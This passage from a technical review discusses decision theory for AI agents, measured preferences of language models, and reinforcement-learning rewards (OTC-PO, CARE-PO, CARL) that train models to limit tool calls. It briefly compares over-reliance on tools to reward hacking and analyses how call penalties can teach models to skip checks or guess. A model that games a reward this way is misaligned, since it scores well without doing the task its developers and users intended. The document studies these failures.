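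If the developer puts the clerks' screen into the model's context, the problem disappears, because the word "approved" then adds nothing to what the model has already seen. Otherwise the training has to change. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if it acts during training and an expert's correct responses provide the error signal. Here, the model would write "approved" in practice cases and then find out which customers were eligible. It would learn that only 70% of the customers it approved were eligible, so its own approval was not evidence of eligibility. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts should have a similar effect. Current agents get a lot of this training, so they are probably less prone to the error than a model trained only to imitate, except perhaps with kinds of action they rarely practiced.

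A model's own text can sometimes be evidence. If a model adds up an invoice line by line, the total is new information, because the steps derive it from the prices. Uncertainty about the total before the addition is logical uncertainty, which ordinary decision theory leaves out. A verdict written without any such steps adds no evidence beyond what the model already had.

Repeated answers are an intermediate case, because a model can see from them how much its answers vary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Starting with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of answers gives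 the model a summary of its uncertainty. They point out that settling is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it. A model can also settle on a wrong answer.

### Whose utility is at issue

The payoffs in the refund case are those of the shop, which is the agent's user. The developer trained the model on a different objective, perhaps a reward for completed tasks. The model's own choices may reveal a third ranking of outcomes that nobody wrote down.

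The descriptive claim is about the model's ranking of outcomes, while the design method uses the shop's ranking. An agent could therefore coherently pursue something the shop doesn't want. It could also give inconsistent answers about whether it would rather save a painting or a parrot, and still follow the shop's table exactly. For the shop, the useful test is whether the agent acts on the payoffs it receives, as in Smolin and Wilder's comparison of instructed thresholds.

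The shop may not be sure of its own payoffs either. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend assigning probabilities to uncertain utilities too, and updating them from feedback. Suppose a wrongful refund is equally likely to cost the shop 10 or 50. The average is still 30, so an agent that must decide immediately, with a 0.7 probability that the refund is due, grants it and expects −2. If the agent first asked the owner for the true figure, it would grant the refund at 10, expecting 4, and refuse it at 50, expecting −7. The average of those is −1.5, which is 0.5 better than deciding without asking.

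### What forced choices reveal about models' preferences

The best-known evidence that models have utilities of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that

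P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

fitted the choices as well as possible. Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

If a model chose by tossing a coin, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, this happened in less than 1% of sets. Larger models' choices also fitted the formula better, and the utility they gave a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

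Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with different answer scales. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries. They also tested five models on survey questions and found that harmless changes, such as reversing the order of the options, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between real countries.

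The two teams disagree mainly about what a forced choice measures. If GPT-4o leans very slightly toward one country, thousands of forced choices will turn that lean into a ranking. A neutral option lets the model give the answer it would presumably defend if asked, that all lives count equally. Both results can be accurate records of behavior, but Khan and colleagues undermine the inference that a ranking under one format reflects a "deeply ingrained" value that would guide the model elsewhere. They don't show that the model is incoherent within either format, since being indifferent between all countries is coherent. They also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the comparison isn't exact.

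"No preference" could also mean that the model has a gap in its preferences of the kind Thornley describes, which a forced choice can't detect. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish a gap from indifference. An indifferent model should then prefer the improved option, while a model with a gap may still have no preference.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did something close to this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 models passed at all seven levels.

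| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. The largest model was not the most coherent, which conflicts with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported. However, Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that one small dip is enough to fail the test. A curve with seven levels has six steps, and a model that slipped independently at each step 5% of the time would pass only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time, so GPT-5.4 Mini's best score is compatible with fairly orderly preferences and occasional slips.

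Other tests from 2026 give mixed results, depending on the axiom and the subject matter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), scores for transitivity in choices between portfolios ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires that adding a third option not change the relative appeal of the first two. This matters for tool use because a developer who adds an "ask a manager" tool doesn't expect the agent to start favoring refusals over refunds. However, a new option can carry information. A "report fraud" button, for example, may reasonably make an agent more suspicious. On moral dilemmas, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking of principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets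 fitting one.

Even coherent preferences may not motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the reward preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

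The models could do better work, since urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful cause made their work worse, so they didn't ignore the consequences entirely, and disbelief in the sponsor probably doesn't explain the result. More likely, picking the better of two outcomes and working toward one are separate habits in these models. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice shouldn't count as evidence of what drives a model elsewhere.

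### Choosing without maximizing expected utility

A developer who doubts the probabilities or finds the arithmetic too demanding can instead use "satisficing", which Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. The agent takes the first option that meets a standard set as good enough. Suppose the refund agent's standard is an expected payoff of 3. Granting at once is worth −2 and refusing −7, so the agent rejects both and considers searching the record. After subtracting 1 for the search itself, searching is worth 4.7 − 1 = 3.7, so the agent searches without evaluating any other tool. This saves work when there are too many options to compare. But the result depends on the order in which the agent considers them, and if the standard is 5, none of these three options meets it.

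Worst-case choice compares the worst that could happen under each option. Taken literally, it is useless for refunds. Granting could lose 30 and refusing could lose only 10, so the agent would refuse a customer who was 99.9% likely to be eligible. A more sensible version considers a range of probabilities. If the agent's honest estimate is "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9", the expected payoffs are:

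| Plan | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now | −10 | −2 | 6 | −10 |
| Refuse now | −5 | −7 | −9 | −9 |
| Search (cost 1), then follow the record | 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Searching is the safest plan by a wide margin. If the agent can't search, it will refuse the request if it follows the cautious rule but grant it if it trusts its estimate of 0.7. The cautious rule can violate the independence axiom, which some philosophers consider irrational and others consider justified because the rule protects against a bad estimate. The rule suits cases where customers are trying to fool the agent, since their behavior can make earlier probability estimates wrong.

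If the same choice comes up thousands of times, an agent can also learn which tool to call without estimating whether any particular customer is eligible. Papamarkou and colleagues mention "bandit" methods, named after slot machines, which record how well each option has worked. Some favor options with few trials, because those options may be better than their records suggest. If one search engine has helped in 70 of 100 cases and another in 3 of 5, such a method will try the second again. This works well for cheap lookups but badly for irreversible payments, where every experiment is at a customer's or the shop's expense.

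Finally, a policy can go straight from the context to an action without explicit beliefs. Many reinforcement learning methods produce such policies, which can match an explicit calculation on cases like those in training but are harder to adjust. If a wrongful refund starts to cost 60 instead of 30, a shop with an explicit controller changes one number, and the probability needed for a refund rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A learned policy may keep using the old cut-off unless it was trained with different payoffs and learned to respond to them.

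## Training a model to call tools only when it needs them

A developer can have a controller choose the tool calls, or try to train the model to choose well. Current agents get much of their training by reinforcement learning, which makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about tools therefore depends on what the score measures.

### Why a reward for correct answers leaves calls free

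The simplest way to score an attempt is to give it 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A correct answer then scores 1 whether the model answered from memory or searched four times first. If searching raises the chance of a correct answer from 97% to 98%, training favors searching, however slow or expensive it is. Training also reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including tool calls that contributed nothing, so the model keeps making them.

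Search-R1, which trains a model to use a search engine, has a reward of this kind. Wang, Qian and colleagues reran it on two Qwen2.5 models in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025). With one training algorithm, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 searches per question on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.3 and 3.7. The larger model searched about twice as often, even though it presumably knew more of the answers already. With another algorithm, it also searched more than the smaller model, but the gap was smaller.

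### The reward in OTC-PO

To put a price on calls, Wang and colleagues multiply the score for correctness by a number that shrinks as calls pile up. They call the method OTC-PO, for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt, and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. In the version where the model attempts each question several times, the formula simplifies to

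reward = correctness × sin(π × m / (m + n)) if n is above 0,

reward = correctness × cos(π × m / (2m + c)) if n is 0,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and c is a constant, set to 4 for search.

Suppose the best attempt so far answered a question correctly after one search, so n = 1 and the attempt earns sin(π/2) = 1. A second correct attempt that searches three times earns sin(3π/4) = 0.71. If a later attempt is correct without searching, n drops to 0. From then on, a correct answer earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one and 0.59 with three, while a wrong answer still earns 0.

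Multiplying the two scores matters because when Wang and colleagues added them instead, the model learned to raise its total by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Once n had dropped to 0, a wrong answer with no calls would have received the full bonus for making few calls.

After a lucky guess, the reward can favor guessing even when searching is more accurate. One correct guess sets n to 0, and the model then earns more on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right alone is more than 0.87 times its chance after one search. If those chances are 80% and 90%, guessing earns 0.80 on average and searching earns 0.78, so saving one search outweighs a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy, but their argument concerns an ideal policy that gets every question right, so it doesn't rule out this problem.

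The table compares OTC-PO with Search-R1 on Natural Questions. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question with one another.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
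| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

Three of the four runs kept or improved their accuracy with far fewer searches. But averages this close to one search per question could also come from a model that has learned to search once every time. The 7B model trained with GRPO averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it answered many questions without searching. Another 7B model, which had a tool for running code, cut its calls from 2.1 to 0.8 per problem on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

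Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This is a poor guide by itself, because a model that never calls a tool and gets one question right has infinite productivity. In the first row of the table, productivity rose by 51% while accuracy fell by almost five points.

### Teaching by example

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained models on written examples instead of a reward. They measure the problem with a tool overuse rate:

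overuse = (share of questions the model can answer alone) × (share of those on which it calls a tool anyway).

A model that can answer 80% of questions without a tool, but calls one on 65% of those, makes unnecessary calls on 52% of all questions. This share is its overuse rate. Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The training set has more than 3,000 questions, each mixing parts that language models usually handle well with parts they don't. A question might need both a fact that rarely changes and one that changed last month. GPT-4o split each question into steps and, guided by the known answers, marked each step as needing a tool or not. The available tools were running code, searching the web and asking the user. The pipeline then ran the tool calls, and GPT-4o wrote a justification for each choice, such as why memory was enough for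 one step but the next needed a search. Human reviewers checked 5% of the data and approved more than 95% of what they checked.

Qian and colleagues trained five Llama and Mistral models on these examples. On average, tool use fell by 24% compared with the original models, and performance rose by 37% over the best alternative, which in some cases was a model trained to reason without tools. Much of the performance gain came from tasks with vague requests, where the trained models recovered far more of the missing details, mostly by asking the user more questions. The changes in mathematics were modest. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.93 calls per problem to 0.88 and gained about two points over its best alternative, while Mistral-Small lost six.

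GPT-4o's labels describe what language models in general find hard, but Qian and colleagues used the same examples to train models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which need help with different things. They also threw out every question whose steps all needed tools or all didn't, so no training question could be answered entirely without tools. That may be why the trained Llama-3.1-8B still averaged 0.76 calls per problem on GSM8K, even though it scored 82% there without tools before this training.

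### Budgets and credit for each step

More recent experiments show that penalizing tool calls can fail badly. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied OTC-PO to newer Qwen3.5 models. The 4B model halved its calls on GAIA, a set of long tasks involving web search, code and files, with no loss of accuracy. But on sets of shorter questions, its accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 52.0% (2WikiMultihopQA) and from 45.2% to 30.6% (HotpotQA). The 27B model almost completely stopped using tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt after about 300 training steps. This is hard to reverse because GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts, and once no attempt includes a call, the comparison can't show what a call would have gained.

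Ye and colleagues replaced the moving target n with a budget B, fixed for each task before training. A judge model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps and lists the evidence they require. The cost of a new attempt is then

u = calls / B + share of the required evidence that the attempt never found,

with repeated calls counted twice, and a correct answer earns

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)),

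where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and γ sets how much each call matters. Take B = 3 and γ = 1. An attempt that finds all the evidence in one call earns 1.29, and one that needs six calls earns 0.62. A correct guess with no calls and no evidence has u = 1 and earns exactly 1, so luck no longer gets the top reward. Wrong answers earn a little for evidence found, but always less than correct ones. To guard against collapse, the researchers also add a stored successful attempt, complete with tool calls, to every group that GRPO compares.

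They trained each model with different values of γ, each tied to a "low effort" or "high effort" tag in the prompt, so the user can choose between them later. On GAIA, the untrained 9B model solved 40.2% of tasks with 8.3 calls per task. After training, it solved 39.8% with 3.4 calls on low effort and 43.8% with 4.4 on high. None of the three models collapsed, but the 9B model lost accuracy on all four sets of shorter questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low-effort tag. By the judge's labels, 21% of the calls that low effort removed on GAIA had been necessary.

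Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, set no price at all. Their method, CARL, trains a second component, called a critic, to estimate the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer. Each step earns the change in that estimate:

credit for a step = estimate after the step − estimate before it.

Suppose the estimate is 0.3 before a search and 0.8 after it, then falls to 0.6 because the model copies down the wrong detail. The search gets a reward of +0.5 and the copying gets −0.2, even if the final answer happens to be right. If the model can already answer the question, a search barely changes the estimate and gets almost no reward. This reward is close to the value of information, measured after the fact and counting only whether the answer is correct.

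Their results for Qwen2.5-7B separate the questions that need a tool from those that don't:

| Measure | CARL | Search-R1 with PPO | Search-R1 with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tool when it was needed | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Called a tool when it wasn't | 38.6% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy when it wasn't needed | 87.0% | 77.2% | 75.1% |

This is stronger evidence of good judgment than a lower call count alone, because CARL dropped unnecessary calls and kept the necessary ones. "Not needed" is a loose label, since it covers any question the original model got right at least once in five attempts without tools. The 3B version still called a tool on a third of the questions its original model had answered correctly all five times. CARL also changes how the model reads search results, so step-by-step credit may not explain the whole difference. It does contribute, though, because the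 3B model's average accuracy fell from 48.0% to 40.9% when Kumar and colleagues instead credited each step with everything that followed it.

Other methods adjust the penalty for tool calls in simpler ways. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes only the calls that GPT-5 Nano labels unnecessary, based on what "a competent model" could do without them, which may not match what the model in training can do. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) tolerates some extra calls before penalizing them, and gives full reward for making no call when none is needed. *AdaTIR* (2026) varies the penalty with difficulty. In a setting that allowed only one call per problem, it reports 44.4% fewer calls on the 2024 AIME and accuracy 6.6 points higher, a gain of about two problems out of 30.

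### Whether delegating stunts a model

In the revised Theory of Agent, Wang and colleagues give a reason besides cost to discourage tool calls. They claim that an agent that keeps handing off tasks it could do itself will not get better at them. When a tool reliably supplies the right answer, calling it is a safe way to earn the reward, so successful attempts contain little reasoning for training to reinforce. The tool also prevents the failures that would have exposed bad reasoning. They compare this to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. They argue for the claim but don't test it.

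The mechanism is plausible, but they apply it to the wrong tasks, those the model can already do reliably and has the least left to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task it gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. The model could therefore learn most from uncertain tasks, but under the theory's rule it uses a tool for those. A developer who believes in the mechanism should have the model practice uncertain tasks without tools during training, then let it call tools for them once customers depend on the answers.

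The original version of *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* concludes that making fewer tool calls develops a model's own reasoning, but its main evidence is accuracy with the tools still available. A model that searches less and scores the same may have known the answers all along. The later version makes the weaker claim that overuse "may also shift reliance toward external tools". A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same questions, one with no penalty for calls, one with a penalty for each call, and one without tools, and then test every copy on new questions with the tools removed. No published experiment seems to have done quite this.

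Two papers offer related but inconclusive evidence. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes DeepEyesV2, an image-reasoning model whose reinforcement learning rewarded only accuracy and format. The model strongly prefers tools, and its reasoning without them remains "under-optimized". This fits the claim, but earlier training on selected examples had already pushed the model toward tools. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) warns that training on tool use can make a model forget how to reason in text alone, and suggests limiting the share of tool-use examples. That would be the loss of an existing skill rather than a failure to improve it.

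Kumar and colleagues tested their 7B model without tools after training it to use them. It scored 74.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% before training, and 91.4% on GSM8K, compared with 91.6%. Learning to use tools therefore did no visible harm. It didn't improve the GSM8K score even though the training included GSM8K questions, but a model that starts above 91% has little room to improve. The experiment also didn't include the Search-R1 model that searched on almost everything, where the result would matter most.

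### What tools add

But discouraging tool calls may also keep a model from solving problems it can't solve by itself. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can realistically produce. Suppose a problem requires the m-bit output of a function that nobody can predict without running it. A model with access to the function gets the output in one call, while a model without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 1/2^m. Reinforcement learning on text alone can't fix this, because it only changes the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce.

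Real functions are rarely this opaque, and a model could in principle work through most programs step by step in text, so Lin and Xu's other argument is more practical. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking them in words takes millions of tokens, more than fit in the context. In their experiments on competition mathematics, a model with a Python tool solved more problems than a text-only model when each had several attempts. The advantage extended to problems that depend more on insight than calculation, because the model also used code to explore and check ideas.

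These findings count against aiming for the fewest possible calls, but they don't directly contradict the Theory of Agent, which counts calls as necessary when a problem is beyond the model's ability. Lin and Xu trained a model to run code earlier and more often, the opposite of what OTC-PO rewards, and its performance didn't suffer.

Relying on tools can't weaken a deployed model whose parameters are frozen, so the decision to call one should depend only on the price of the call, the delay and the risk of a bad result. Preserving the model's ability to answer without tools still has a practical use, because tools break. Kumar and colleagues made their 7B model call a tool on questions it could answer alone, then replaced the result with garbage. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0%, so the model could mostly, but not entirely, fall back on what it knew.

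### How a price on calls goes wrong

A penalty on tool calls that ignores the stakes trains a model to skip checks it should make. Suppose the refund agent's credence that the customer is eligible is 0.8, and the record is right 90% of the time. These probabilities match the earlier example, so an OTC-PO reward favors deciding without a search. But with the shop's payoffs, granting the refund at once is worth 2 and searching first is worth 5.8 before costs, so the reward trains the agent to skip a search that would add 3.8 before costs.

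Training on the shop's own payoffs would help, but the deduction for each search has to be subtracted from the payoff, not applied as a multiplier. A wrongful refund scores −30, and multiplying by 0.87 for one search turns this into −26, so a pointless search would soften the penalty. Subtraction goes wrong mainly when the reward for making fewer calls is about as large as the reward for a right answer, as it was when Wang and colleagues tried it. A small deduction in the same unit as the payoffs avoids this. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that aggressive penalties can make training unstable, and that a small fixed limit on calls stops the model from finishing problems that need several steps.

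The average number of calls reveals none of these faults, so a developer needs other measurements:

| Fault | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Skipped checks | How often the model calls a tool on questions it fails without one |
| Confident guesses | Stated confidence against accuracy, on questions it answers without a call |
| Accuracy lost on hard tasks | Accuracy by number of steps required, and on kinds of questions absent from training |
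| Fewer calls, no better chosen | Call rates for questions that need a tool and questions that don't, side by side |

Two models might each cut their tool calls from 100 to 50 on a test of 100 questions, half of which need a tool. The first calls a tool on 45 of the questions that need one and 5 of the others. The second calls on 25 of each, which is no better than chance. If the tool always works and both models can answer the other questions alone, the first gets 95 right and the second 75. If the tool helps only a fifth of the time, the scores are 59 and 55, and a small test could easily miss the difference. It would still be clear from the call rates on the two kinds of question, which are 90% and 10% for the first model and 50% on both for the second.

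To find the checks a model skipped, the developer has to run the questions on which it made no call. *PRIOR* (2026) used a judge to rate the calls its models made, and notes that such ratings can't measure how often a model answered directly when a tool would have helped. After training, the developer also has to measure again which tasks need a tool, because the model may have learned to do some of them without one.

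*PRIOR* also tests each trained model with and without tools on the same 6,431 questions and subtracts the accuracy without tools from the accuracy with them. The difference is hard to interpret without both scores. Suppose a model scores 60% without tools and 70% with them before training, and the gap grows to 20 points afterwards. The model may have learned to use its tools better, scoring 60% and 80%, or it may have lost some of its own ability and now need tools to make up for it, scoring 50% and 70%.
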